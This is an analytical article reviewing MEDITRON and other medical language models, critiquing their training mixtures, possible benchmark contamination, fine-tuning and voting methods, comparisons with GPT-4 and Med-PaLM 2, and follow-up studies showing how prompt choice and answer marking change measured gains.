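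The researchers tried adding code to the pretraining data because some earlier work had suggested that it improves reasoning. With 10 billion tokens of code, the model scored only 35.1 percent on MedQA, almost nine points below a Llama 2 with no medical pretraining. They concluded that code doesn't help at this scale. But the result is odd, because the same fine-tuned model dropped to 47.2 percent on MedMCQA and still scored 55.8 percent on MMLU-Medical. A model that had lost its medical knowledge should have done badly on both. Perhaps the fine-tuning in this run went wrong.

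For the quality-weighted mixture, the researchers removed animal studies, preprints and retracted papers, and asked doctors to score the remaining kinds of paper by how reliable and ready for practice they were. A paper's total score determined how often it appeared in the mixture. For example, a paper tagged only as a phase III trial got 0.6 points for its type. If it was also recent, among the most cited, and in a journal that the clinical reference service UpToDate reviews, it got one more point for each, or 3.6 in total. It then appeared four or five times, while an ordinary case report in an obscure journal appeared once.

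Hernández Cano and colleagues rejected the weighted mixture because it did worse than papers with replay. The comparison was unfair because the weighted mixture contained no replay data. It scored 54.7 percent, about the same as plain papers at 54.6 percent. The researchers acknowledge that weighting might have made the model's answers more useful in a clinic or less reliant on treatments untested on people. Multiple-choice tests can't measure either effect, so finding out would have taken expert reviewers.

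The chosen mixture scored 2.7 points higher on average than papers with replay, but the two averages are the same without PubMedQA, where the score rose from 63.2 to 74.4 percent. The MedQA score rose by one point, or about 13 questions, which is less than one standard error, and the MMLU-Medical score fell by about two points. The researchers added the abstracts and guidelines together, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines.

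The winning mixture's scores on PubMedQA, MedMCQA and MedQA are identical to the published results for MEDITRON-7B, so the researchers apparently chose the mixture using the same questions on which they reported its results. This also weakens the whole comparison, because picking the best of six favours a mixture that happened to score well by chance on those questions. MedQA includes 1,272 development questions to avoid this problem.

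### Did the model already know the PubMedQA answers?

In PubMedQA, the model receives each abstract without its conclusion. For example, one question is whether double balloon enteroscopy, a way of examining the small intestine, is effective and safe outside specialist centres. The model is given the figures for 66 patients, but not the conclusion that the procedure appeared equally safe and effective there.

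Hernández Cano and colleagues assembled GAP-Replay, which contains about 16 million abstracts, four years after PubMedQA came out in 2019. The corpus may therefore include many of PubMedQA's 500 test abstracts with their conclusions intact. The researchers describe no step for removing these abstracts, and the only overlap check in their appendix compares the MedQA test questions with a set of practice questions that have written explanations. So contamination could explain the jump on PubMedQA.

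But results from other groups suggest a different explanation, because 74.4 percent is not a high PubMedQA score for a fine-tuned model of this size. *PMC-LLaMA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports 73.4 percent for the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuned on exam questions without any medical pretraining, although it used a larger set of 1,000 test questions. *BioMistral* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2024) reports 75.7 percent for a fine-tuned general model, Mistral 7B Instruct. *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports 75.0 percent even for GPT-2, a small general model from 2019. The result to explain may be the low scores of the other mixtures and of Llama 2 itself, which were only about 62 percent.

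PubMedQA questions have only three possible answers (yes, no or maybe), so a model's score can depend heavily on which one it tends to favour. Labrak and colleagues trained Mistral further on medical papers, and its PubMedQA score with three solved examples in the prompt fell from 72.2 to 37.6 percent. They then compressed the medical model to run on smaller computers, which raised the score to 61.7 percent with one method and lowered it to 22.4 percent with another. Compression doesn't add medical knowledge, so these swings most likely come from changes in which answer the model favours. Fine-tuning raised the medical model's score to 77.5 percent.

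Abstracts usually go from findings to conclusion in a few sentences, much as a model must do on PubMedQA, so training on them may have fixed the same kind of problem in Llama 2. Both explanations could be partly right. Anyone with the corpus could check which of the 500 test abstracts it contains and compare the model's accuracy on those with its accuracy on the rest.

### Fine-tuning for each test

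After continued pretraining, MEDITRON could continue a text, but it had no training in answering questions. Hernández Cano and colleagues then fine-tuned it on each test's own training questions:

- MedQA: 10,178 questions with five options. They used the same fine-tuned model for the four-option version of the test.
- MedMCQA: 159,669 questions, after they removed those without an explanation.
- PubMedQA: 200,000 questions with automatically generated answers, because experts had labelled only 1,000 and half of those were the test.
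- MMLU-Medical: none, because MMLU has no training questions. They used the model fine-tuned on MedMCQA.

Training went through each set three times, with much smaller adjustments to the model than in the first stage. Each resulting model was trained on the format of a particular exam, so MEDITRON's scores on the four tests come from at least three different models. A hospital that wanted one assistant for its staff could not get all of these scores from a single model.

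The researchers also wanted versions that reason in writing, which required training questions with explanations. MedQA has no explanations, so they used another set of similar questions with explanations written by people. Because this set could have included MedQA's test questions, they checked for overlap. A program listed every run of eight consecutive words in the test questions and removed a training question if at least 80 percent of its own eight-word runs were on the list. This method finds near-copies but misses questions that describe the same case in different words.

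### Other recipes

Several groups built medical models at about the same time, but they chose different kinds of text and different proportions of general text. Wu and colleagues in Shanghai trained PMC-LLaMA on papers and textbooks, and Labrak and colleagues at two French universities trained BioMistral on papers alone. Peng and colleagues at the University of Florida trained GatorTronGPT on hospital notes and more than twice as much general text. *Me-LLaMA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a group led from Yale and Florida combined papers and notes.

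| Model | Starting point | Parameters | Medical text | Share of general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDITRON | Llama 2 | 7 or 70 billion | 46 billion tokens of papers, abstracts and guidelines | 1% |
| PMC-LLaMA | LLaMA | 7 or 13 billion | 79 billion tokens of papers and textbooks | 5% |
| BioMistral | Mistral 7B Instruct | 7 billion | 3 billion tokens of papers | None |
| GatorTronGPT | None (trained from scratch) | 5 or 20 billion | 82 billion words of hospital notes | 70% |
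| Me-LLaMA | Llama 2 | 13 or 70 billion | 103 billion tokens of papers, abstracts and notes | 20% |

PMC-LLaMA's training collection includes 75 billion tokens of papers and only 4 billion of textbooks, but Wu and colleagues considered textbooks more useful for basic knowledge. They filled each batch with 15 parts textbook, four parts papers and one part general text, and stopped after five passes through the books. By then the model had trained on about 20 billion tokens from books, counting repeats, but only about 5 billion from papers, or 7 percent of the papers collected.

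In trials on the 7-billion-parameter model, training on papers alone lowered the PubMedQA score by about four points and hardly changed the MedQA score. Adding books brought PubMedQA to slightly above its starting score and raised MedQA by about one point. Fine-tuning on a broad mix of explained exam questions, doctor–patient conversations and medical definitions had a larger effect. On the 13-billion-parameter model, it raised MedQA from 48.2 to 56.4 percent, compared with a gain of 2.7 points from the papers and books together.

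Xie and colleagues also found that fine-tuning took far less computing time than continued pretraining, which took about 700 hours on 160 GPUs (112,000 GPU-hours) for their 70-billion-parameter model. A pass of fine-tuning took about 70 hours on eight GPUs (560 GPU-hours). They recommend that groups with little computing power start with fine-tuning. Training from scratch takes even more computing time than continued pretraining. GatorTronGPT's 20-billion-parameter version needed 560 GPUs for about 20 days, over six times MEDITRON-70B's total GPU-hours for a model less than a third the size.

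Xie and colleagues argue that Me-LLaMA forgot less because a fifth of its text was general. In their comparison, PMC-LLaMA lost about 2.7 percent on both general and medical tasks, MEDITRON lost about 1 percent on general tasks, and Me-LLaMA improved on both. But PMC-LLaMA had a larger share of general text than MEDITRON and did worse, so that share can't be the whole explanation. The models also differ in starting point, medical text and training settings. A better test would vary only the share of general text and measure general ability.

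Labrak and colleagues used no replay. They dealt with the problem after training by merging BioMistral with the general model it came from, combining the two sets of parameters in equal parts without further training. The best merged model averaged 55.4 percent over ten tests with solved examples in the prompt, compared with 50.3 for BioMistral and 51.2 for the original. Its PubMedQA score recovered to 68.1 percent, from 37.6 for BioMistral. Merging takes very little compute, which makes it attractive to small groups.

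### What hospital notes add, and why they are hard to share

Papers and guidelines mostly describe groups of patients in full sentences, while hospital notes describe one patient at a time, often in shorthand. A doctor might write "pt c/o SOB x3d, denies CP" for a patient who has been short of breath for three days but has no chest pain. Notes also record what doctors ordered and how the patient did over the following days. A model that summarises records or searches them for side effects must handle this kind of writing, which is rare in published papers.

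Training on clinical notes does not seem to help much with exams. GatorTronGPT scored 45.1 percent on MedQA, the same as BioLinkBERT, a much smaller model trained on biomedical papers. The evidence for using notes is stronger on tasks that involve clinical text. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three 70-billion-parameter models on such tasks and scored them from 0 to 1. In sorting transcribed medical reports by category, Me-LLaMA scored 0.54, Llama 2 scored 0.46 and MEDITRON only 0.28. In summarising chest X-ray reports, Me-LLaMA scored 0.48 and MEDITRON 0.46. But Llama 2 did slightly better than either medical model at picking out medical terms in notes.

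Clinical notes made up only 5 percent of Me-LLaMA's training text, and Xie and colleagues did not train a version without them, so its lead may come from the larger corpus or the additional general text. Me-LLaMA may also have had an advantage on the X-ray report task because those reports come from MIMIC, the public archive of hospital records that supplied its notes.

Privacy is the obstacle to using more notes. Hospitals can run software that removes names, dates and other identifying details, but Peng and colleagues point out that no automatic system removes all of them. *A large language model for electronic health records*, an earlier paper on the same Florida archive, reports 290 million notes from almost 2.5 million patients. If the software missed something in one note in a thousand, 290,000 notes would contain identifying details.

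Releasing only the trained model doesn't fully solve this, because language models can memorise passages and repeat them. Anyone can download MEDITRON, but people who want Me-LLaMA must first get credentials from PhysioNet, the site that distributes MIMIC, and sign an agreement on how they will use the data. For privacy reasons, Xie and colleagues also could not send patient records to OpenAI, so they compared Me-LLaMA with GPT-4 on only eight of their 12 datasets.

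To try to get around the problem, Peng and colleagues had GatorTronGPT write 20 billion words of artificial notes, then trained smaller models on them for tasks such as finding drugs and diagnoses in a record. A small model trained on only 5 billion words of artificial notes matched or beat GatorTron, an earlier Florida model trained on real ones. The researchers suggest this is because real notes are very repetitive, while the artificial ones were more varied.

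They also showed two doctors 60 passages, half written by GatorTronGPT and half by colleagues at their hospital. The doctors identified the source correctly 49 percent of the time, about the same as chance. Artificial notes would be much easier to share than real ones, as long as the model had not copied parts of real patients' records into them.

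## What MEDITRON-70B scored and where the gains came from

MEDITRON-70B scored 70.2 percent on the four-option MedQA questions, about ten points above the rough human pass mark. Hernández Cano and colleagues reached this score by combining continued pretraining on medical text, fine-tuning on exam questions, written reasoning, and a vote over five answers. They also applied every step except the medical pretraining to the original Llama 2 70B, so the difference between the two models at each stage is the best measure of what 42,500 GPU-hours of medical pretraining achieved.

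The table gives accuracy in percent on the four-option questions. The last column shows MEDITRON's lead when the same questions had all five options.

| How the model answered | Llama 2 70B | MEDITRON-70B | Lead, four options | Lead, five options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, no fine-tuning | 58.4 | 59.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned, most probable next token | 61.3 | 65.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
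| Fine-tuned, written reasoning | 63.9 | 67.8 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuned, vote over five written answers | 63.8 | 70.2 | 6.4 | 2.9 |

### Four steps to 70.2 percent

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers gave each model five solved examples and took its most probable next token as its answer, averaging the results over three random draws of examples. MEDITRON's lead of 1.4 points is about 18 questions out of 1,273, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

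Fine-tuning on the 10,178 training questions raised Llama 2's score by 2.9 points and MEDITRON's by 5.6. But when the same fine-tuned models were tested on five-option questions, MEDITRON's lead was 1.5 points, down from 3.0 before fine-tuning. The first result might suggest that MEDITRON had learned facts from the papers that it could use only after training on exam questions, but the second doesn't fit that explanation.

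Written reasoning added about 2.5 points to both models. Part of this gain may come from different training data, because the versions that reason in writing were trained on the separate set of questions with explanations.

Voting helped only MEDITRON, which gained 2.4 points while Llama 2 lost 0.1. Voting makes a model more likely to give the answer it already produces most often. If each sampled answer to a question has a 60 percent chance of being right, and the wrong answers are all the same option, a majority of five is right 68 percent of the time, but that falls to 32 percent if each sample has only a 40 percent chance. Voting therefore raises a score when the model's most frequent answer is right on most of the questions where its answers vary.

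MEDITRON-70B's headline score is 11.8 points above that of Llama 2 given five examples. The share of this gain due to medical pretraining depends on the order in which the steps are counted. Fine-tuning, reasoning and voting raised Llama 2's score by 5.4 points without medical pretraining, which leaves 6.4 for pretraining if it is counted last. Counted first, pretraining added only 1.4. Medical pretraining therefore accounts for between about an eighth and just over half of the gain. On the five-option questions, the total gain is 15.4 points, and pretraining accounts for about a fifth of it in either order. Most of the rest came from fine-tuning, which alone raised Llama 2's score from 49.0 to 59.2 percent.

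### Twenty votes instead of five

In April 2024, the same team published a follow-up, *MEDITRON: Open Medical Foundation Models Adapted for Clinical Practice* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), which took the vote over 20 written answers instead of five. MEDITRON's score on four-option MedQA rose to 75.8 percent and Llama 2's to 69.2 percent. With 20 votes, Llama 2 came within a point of MEDITRON's headline 2023 score despite having no medical pretraining.

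More votes should help, and in the example above, 20 votes would be right about 81 percent of the time instead of 68. Still, a gain of more than five points on MedQA for both models is large, and other results in the follow-up hardly changed. Both models' MMLU-Medical scores and MEDITRON's PubMedQA score match the 2023 figures to the decimal. That is unlikely if the researchers had sampled new answers for those tests, so they may have rerun only some of the tests, and something besides the number of votes may have changed for MedQA.

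The follow-up strengthens the case for medical pretraining on one point. MEDITRON led by 6.6 points on the four-option version of the test and 6.0 on the five-option version, so the results are now consistent across the two. Leads of that size are well beyond chance. The best estimate from the team's own experiments is that medical pretraining added about six points on MedQA when both models used voting, and fewer when they didn't.

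### The other three tests

The table gives the 2023 scores of the two 70-billion-parameter models, with Llama 2 first and MEDITRON second.

| How the model answered | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MMLU-Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, no fine-tuning | 52.4 / 53.3 | 72.8 / 79.8 | 71.3 / 71.5 |
| Fine-tuned, most probable next token | 62.7 / 65.1 | 78.0 / 80.0 | 74.7 / 73.6 |
| Fine-tuned, written reasoning | 62.1 / 63.2 | 79.8 / 81.0 | 76.7 / 74.9 |
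| Fine-tuned, vote over five written answers | 62.6 / 66.0 | 80.0 / 81.6 | 77.9 / 77.6 |

On MedMCQA, most of the gain came from fine-tuning, which added more than ten points to each model. MEDITRON's final lead of 3.4 points over Llama 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test has 4,183 questions. Again, voting helped MEDITRON but did little for Llama 2.

Before fine-tuning, MEDITRON led Llama 2 by seven points on PubMedQA, apparently the clearest benefit of medical pretraining. After fine-tuning, the lead with voting was only 1.6 points, or eight questions out of 500. Llama 2's score before fine-tuning also depended heavily on which five examples were in the prompt, with a reported spread of 7.3 points across the three draws, compared with 0.5 for MEDITRON. This fits the earlier suspicion that training on abstracts steadied the model's choice between yes, no and maybe. Fine-tuning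 on 200,000 questions then raised MEDITRON's score by only 0.2 points.

MMLU-Medical has no training questions, so it is the best check of whether medical pretraining helps on an exam the model wasn't trained on. MEDITRON trailed Llama 2 in all three fine-tuned settings, by 1.1, 1.8 and 0.3 points. With voting, it did better in genetics and nutrition and worse in college medicine and biology, but each subject has few questions. The gaps are too small to show that medical pretraining did harm, but it gave no visible advantage here.

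The paper's conclusion nevertheless states that MEDITRON outperforms all open models "on all medical benchmarks". Its own figures for MMLU-Medical contradict this.

### The 7-billion-parameter model

Before fine-tuning, MEDITRON-7B did no better than Llama 2 7B on the harder exams. With three solved examples, it scored 28.7 percent on five-option MedQA, compared with 29.1 for Llama 2 7B, and 36.3 percent on MedMCQA, compared with 37.9. Random guessing would give 20 percent on MedQA and 25 percent on MedMCQA. MEDITRON-7B was 20 points ahead on PubMedQA, but the reported spread for Llama 2 7B on that test was 51 points, so the comparison means very little.

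After fine-tuning, the smaller MEDITRON led on every test except MMLU-Medical:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | MEDITRON-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, four options | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| MedQA, five options | 44.0 | 47.9 |
| MedMCQA | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| PubMedQA | 61.8 | 74.4 |
| MMLU-Medical | 56.3 | 55.6 |

More than half of MEDITRON-7B's average lead over Llama-2-7B came from PubMedQA. Neither model reached 60 percent on MedQA. Zephyr-7B, a general model which the researchers ran as released, beat MEDITRON-7B on MMLU-Medical by almost eight points.

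### Scores during training

Hernández Cano and colleagues also saved copies of the large model during its pretraining and tested each with five solved examples. The last column is calculated from the others, leaving out PubMedQA.

| Training steps | MMLU-Medical | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MedQA, five options | MedQA, four options | Average | Average without PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
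| 0 (Llama 2) | 71.3 | 72.8 | 52.4 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 57.8 |
| 5,000 | 70.2 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 57.3 | 61.2 | 56.7 |
| 10,000 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 52.3 | 49.8 | 57.0 | 61.4 | 57.3 |
| 15,000 | 70.8 | 78.9 | 51.3 | 48.9 | 57.7 | 61.5 | 57.2 |
| 23,000 (final) | 71.5 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 52.0 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 59.2 |

The average score rose at every checkpoint, which the researchers present as steady improvement. Almost all of the early rise came from PubMedQA, which jumped by 6.4 points in the first 5,000 steps and then levelled off. On the other tests, the model was slightly worse than Llama 2, its base model, for most of its training. After 15,000 steps, about two thirds of the way through, it still scored below Llama 2 on every exam set.

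The exam scores then rose by one to three points between the last two checkpoints. The researchers read the early dips as a sign that continued pretraining helps only at large scale. That may be right, and a model could lose accuracy before it gains. But their interpretation depends on a single final checkpoint, and earlier scores had moved up and down by about a point with no clear trend. A second run, or more checkpoints near the end, would have shown whether the scores were still climbing.

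### Comparisons with GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2

According to the paper's abstract, MEDITRON-70B outperforms GPT-3.5 and Med-PaLM and is "within 5% of ...". In EPFL's launch statement, the lead author, Zeming Chen, repeated the last two figures and described both GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 as "currently tailored to medical knowledge". Med-PaLM 2 is, but GPT-4 is a general model.

The 5 and 10 percent figures appear to be averages over several tests. On four-option MedQA, MEDITRON was 11.2 points behind GPT-4 and 16.3 behind Med-PaLM 2. Averaged over MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, it was only about 3.4 points behind GPT-4, because it was 7.2 points ahead on PubMedQA. Without PubMedQA, the average gap is 8.8 points.

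Hernández Cano and colleagues did not run any of the four commercial models. They copied the scores from other papers, whose researchers had tested the models in quite different ways:

| Model | Four-option MedQA | How it got the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.6 | As released, five solved examples, one token |
| Med-PaLM | 67.2 | Light tuning, solved examples with reasoning, vote over several answers |
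| MEDITRON-70B | 70.2 | Fine-tuned on exam questions, written reasoning, vote over five answers |
| GPT-4 | 81.4 | As released, five solved examples, one token |
| Med-PaLM 2 | Up to 86.5 | Fine-tuned on exam questions, up to 44 written answers per question |

The GPT scores come from *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, in which Nori and colleagues used the simplest prompts they could to set a baseline. (The 86.1 percent often cited for GPT-4 belongs to the base version, before OpenAI's safety and instruction training.) The fairest comparison is with MEDITRON's score when given five examples and limited to a one-token answer. GPT-4 scores 81.4 percent to MEDITRON's 59.8. This comparison still slightly favours the GPT models, because Nori and colleagues made them choose one of the option letters.

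The same comparison weakens the claim about GPT-3.5, because Llama 2 was already almost five points ahead of GPT-3.5 without any medical pretraining. Llama 2 scored 58.4 percent with five examples.

GPT-4 might not have gained much from writing out its reasoning. Nori and colleagues tried a basic version of this on the official USMLE sample exam and found no improvement. They did not test voting or fine-tuning on exam questions, either of which might have widened GPT-4's lead.

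The comparison with Google's models is more even, and in one respect it favours Google. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on the MedQA training questions, as the MEDITRON team did, and also on 182,822 questions from MedMCQA. Their most elaborate method, ensemble refinement, had the model write 11 answers, read them all, write 33 refined answers and then take a vote. MEDITRON voted over only five answers. Med-PaLM was tuned much more lightly, and MEDITRON's lead of 3.0 points over it, or about 38 questions, is not clearly more than chance.

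Copying scores also introduces small errors. The 2024 follow-up lists 67.6 percent as Med-PaLM's MedQA score, but that is the score of Flan-PaLM, the general model Google used to make Med-PaLM.

The researchers tested the open medical models themselves, but not in the same way as MEDITRON. The best was Med42, which the company M42 made by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on medical tasks. The team did not fine-tune it separately for each test because its makers had already trained it on these question sets. They also took only its most probable next token as its answer. On four-option MedQA, Med42 scored 63.9 percent, against 65.4 for MEDITRON answering the same way, a difference of about 19 questions. MEDITRON's average lead over Med42 was 5.4 points, and PubMedQA accounted for 70 percent of it.

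### What the researchers left untested

Hernández Cano and colleagues concluded that continued pretraining on medical text improves a model's medical reasoning and brings a 70-billion-parameter model close to much larger commercial ones. Their evidence is almost entirely multiple-choice accuracy.

MEDITRON's developers made two small attempts to look beyond exam scores. One used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. MEDITRON-70B averaged 71.2 percent on its four health-related categories, compared with 54.8 percent for Llama 2. These categories are small. Every model's science score is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests that the category has nine questions, so MEDITRON's 33-point lead there would be three questions.

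The other was a handful of questions from doctors about subjects such as self-harm, medical ethics and race, with a doctor's comment on each of MEDITRON's answers. Most of the comments are favourable. When asked whether beetroot works for a bladder infection, MEDITRON described an unnamed study in which six weeks of beetroot juice had significantly reduced infections. The doctor commented that there is no evidence for the treatment and that a reader might take the answer to mean that it works. Llama 2 and ChatGPT gave more cautious answers. The paper includes no scores for these answers and no count of harmful ones.

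In a 2024 follow-up by Chen and colleagues, sixteen physicians wrote 244 difficult questions, such as how to treat a child with malaria in Uganda who can't take medicine by mouth. At least seven of them rated each of MEDITRON-70B's answers on 17 criteria. They judged that 86 percent of the answers were unlikely to cause harm and that 9 percent could cause severe harm if someone followed them exactly. Completeness had the lowest approval, 70 percent.

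The physicians rated only MEDITRON. Without ratings of Llama 2 on the same questions, we can't tell whether the medical pretraining made the answers safer. Each answer was also a single reply, the most consistent of 15 attempts, so MEDITRON could not ask where the patient was before giving advice, though the physicians often expected it to.

Neither paper includes a test with patients, so the randomised controlled trials that the 2023 safety advisory calls for had yet to be done. Such a trial would randomly assign doctors or patients to have the model's help or go without it, then compare patient outcomes between the two groups.

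## Medical models compared with general ones

Hernández Cano and colleagues compared MEDITRON mainly with its base model, Llama 2. That comparison shows what the medical training added, but it isn't enough to decide which model a hospital should install, because a medical model can outperform its base model and still do worse than a newer general model with no medical training. Researchers have tested both the effect of medical training and how medical models compare with newer general ones, but their experiments differ and their results partly conflict.

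### Med-PaLM 2 against GPT-4

Google built its first medical model, Med-PaLM, from Flan-PaLM, a general model it had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. According to the survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), Google adapted Flan-PaLM to medicine through instruction prompt tuning on 40 examples from a panel of clinicians. Prompt tuning leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adjusts only a short list of extra numbers placed before every question, in effect searching for the best opening instruction without having to put it into words. Forty examples can't add much medical knowledge this way, though they can change the form and tone of the answers. The MedQA scores fit this, since the two models were within half a point of each other.

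For Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues switched to a newer general model, PaLM 2, and also added fine-tuning on exam questions and elaborate voting. Because they made these changes together, the 19-point rise on MedQA doesn't show how much the medical tuning contributed.

The Med-PaLM 2 researchers asked physicians to compare long answers to 1,066 health questions of the kind the public asks. On eight of nine criteria, the physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those written by other physicians. On 240 further questions, designed to expose the weaknesses of language models, Med-PaLM 2 did better than Med-PaLM on every criterion. These tests are closer than MedQA to how people would use such a model. But they compared Med-PaLM 2 only with physicians and an older Google model, so they don't show whether a general model like GPT-4 would have done as well.

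In November 2023, the team that had earlier tested GPT-4 with plain prompts published *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* The paper introduced Medprompt, a three-part method for prompting GPT-4 that leaves its parameters unchanged.

- **Similar solved examples.** A program converts every MedQA training question into a list of numbers, arranged so that questions on related subjects get similar lists. For each test question it finds the five closest training questions and puts them in the prompt. A question about a toddler with noisy breathing might then come with solved questions about croup and inhaled objects, where ordinary few-shot prompting would use the same five examples every time.
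- **Self-written reasoning.** GPT-4 writes a step-by-step explanation for the training questions in advance. The program keeps an explanation only if it ends in the official answer. This removes many bad explanations, but not those that reach the right answer by a faulty route.
- **Voting over shuffled options.** GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer. Language models tend to favour certain positions in a list. If GPT-4 picks an option only because it is in first place, its five answers will scatter, whereas an answer it would choose in any position will win the vote.

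With Medprompt, GPT-4 became the first model to score above 90 percent on MedQA. It got just under 10 percent of the questions wrong, a 27 percent reduction from Med-PaLM 2's error rate of 13.5 percent. It also got the best score so far on all nine question sets in MultiMedQA, the collection Google had used, with about a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2 used.

The researchers emphasise that Medprompt uses no medical expertise. GPT-4 had no medical tuning, but the method draws on about 10,000 medical exam questions with official answers, which experts had to write. A user with an unusual question and no such library would get only part of the benefit. The result shows that a general model can get the top exam score without medical tuning, but not that tuning did nothing for PaLM 2, because PaLM 2 and GPT-4 differ in almost everything else. Researchers can isolate the effect of medical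 training only by testing the same model with and without it.

### Seven medical models against their own base models

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared each of seven open medical models with the general model its developers had started from. The medical models were both sizes of MEDITRON, two sizes of OpenBioLLM, Clinical Camel, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM. The researchers used 13 question sets: MedQA with four and with five options, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and nine medical subjects from MMLU. They left out Clinical Camel's two MedQA results because its developers had trained it on some MedQA questions, leaving 89 comparisons.

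Models react strongly to details of the prompt that make no difference to a person, and the best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another. The researchers therefore searched for a good prompt for each model separately. They generated ten formats at random, which differed in such things as the heading before the question, the brackets around the option letters, and whether a line break or a semicolon separated the options. They added one format written by hand and drew ten different sets of three solved examples. That makes 11 × 10 = 110 combinations. For each question set, they ran the model with every combination on up to 500 spare questions and used the winner on the real test. (Where a developer had published a complete format, as for BioMistral, they kept it and searched only over the examples.)

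The search is of limited use for the MMLU subjects, which have only 11 to 33 spare questions each. With 110 combinations and 11 questions, many combinations must tie for first place, and the choice among them is close to random. This affects both models in a pair, so it probably adds noise without favouring either.

To decide whether a lead was real, they used a method called the bootstrap. For MedQA, a program draws one of the 1,273 test questions at random, records which of the two models got it right, puts it back, and repeats this until it has 1,273 draws. Some questions come up several times and others never. The program calculates the medical model's lead on this new "test" and repeats the whole procedure 10,000 times. The medical model wins if the middle 95 percent of those leads are all above zero, loses if they are all below zero, and otherwise ties. For the pair in the earlier MedQA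 example, with a lead of 26 questions (113 against 87), the middle 95 percent would run from about −2 to 54, so the result is a tie.

With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 11 of the 89 cases, tied 44 and lost 34. The paper reports rates of 12.1, 49.8 and 38.2 percent, which are averages of the seven models' separate rates. If all the models were equally good, a test of this kind would produce about two wins and two losses by chance, which is far below the 34 losses but not far below the 11 wins.

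Only two medical models won more often than they lost. BioMistral won on six sets and lost on none, but both it and its base model, an early version of Mistral 7B, were weak in absolute terms. OpenBioLLM-70B won on four sets and lost on none, though without the solved examples it won on one and lost on three.

Some of the ties may be due to small test sets. Nine of the 13 sets are single MMLU subjects with 100 to 310 questions. If two models give different results on 25 of the 100 genetics questions, one has to answer about ten more correctly than the other to count as the winner. A real improvement of two or three points on a set of that size would nearly always count as a tie.

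### The two MEDITRON pairs

The researchers collected answers in two ways. In the free version, the model wrote its answer in its own words, and a program marked it right only if the text matched the correct option. The model got no credit for repeating the whole list of options or naming two of them. In the restricted version, the program compared only the probabilities of the option letters. The table gives the number of question sets, out of 13, on which each MEDITRON won, tied and lost against its Llama 2 counterpart.

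| How the models answered | MEDITRON-70B | MEDITRON-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer, no solved examples | 0 won, 8 tied, 5 lost | 0 won, 9 tied, 4 lost |
| Free answer, three solved examples | 0 won, 9 tied, 4 lost | 0 won, 3 tied, 10 lost |
| Option letters only, no solved examples | 4 won, 6 tied, 3 lost | 3 won, 10 tied, 0 lost |
| Option letters only, three solved examples | 2 won, 9 tied, 2 lost | 1 won, 12 tied, 0 lost |

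MEDITRON-7B lost on ten sets when it answered freely and on none when it had to pick a letter. A model that lacked the medical knowledge would have lost both ways, so most of those ten losses must come from answers in an unusable form. The pattern was similar but weaker for the seven models together. With three solved examples, restricting answers to option letters cut the loss rate from 38.2 to 14.7 percent and hardly changed the win rate, from 12.1 to 11.2 percent. The finding that medical pretraining seldom produced a clear improvement at this stage is firm, but the evidence that it made models worse depends much more on how the answers were marked.

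This agrees with the small lead that Hernández Cano and colleagues found for MEDITRON-70B before fine-tuning. Jeong and colleagues ran the full search for MEDITRON because they could not reliably reproduce its published few-shot scores with the prompt format in its code.

They then repeated the comparison in the way they think many developers do it, choosing the best prompt for the medical model and using it for the base model too. With no solved examples and free answers, MEDITRON-7B went from winning on none of the 13 sets to winning on ten, although neither model had changed. MEDITRON-70B went from no wins to three. Clinical Camel, with three solved examples, went from no wins and four losses to six wins and no losses in 11 cases. On one MMLU subject, the best prompts for Clinical Camel and Llama 2 had the same wording apart from the examples, and differed mainly in the punctuation around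 the headings "Question" and "Answer".

When the researchers also dropped the bootstrap and counted any lead as a win, the medical models' overall win rate without solved examples rose from 9.4 to 70.5 percent. A developer can reach the higher figure without intending to mislead, by refining the prompt for the new model and reusing it for the old one.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models had already been trained on much of the material. Nearly all of the medical models were further trained mainly on PubMed papers, and PubMed text is common in the open collections that developers use to train general models. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Meta can check it for Llama 2.

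### Hospital notes and fine-tuning

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) added three versions of Med42 and eight question sets based on real hospital notes. Four sets ask whether a patient's note shows asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity. Two ask what an abbreviation means in context, a common problem in notes, where "RA" can stand for rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or room air. One asks whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note, and one asks general questions about a patient's record.

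Five of these eight sets have notes so long that three solved examples would not fit in most models' prompts, so the few-shot comparison covers only the other three sets, which give 30 cases. The medical models won eight cases (26.7 percent), tied five (16.7 percent) and lost 17 (56.7 percent). MEDITRON-70B won one, tied one and lost one, and MEDITRON-7B won one and lost two. Without solved examples, MEDITRON-70B could be tested on all eight sets, and it won none, tied two and lost six. MEDITRON's training corpus had no hospital notes, so an improvement here would have been more surprising than these results.

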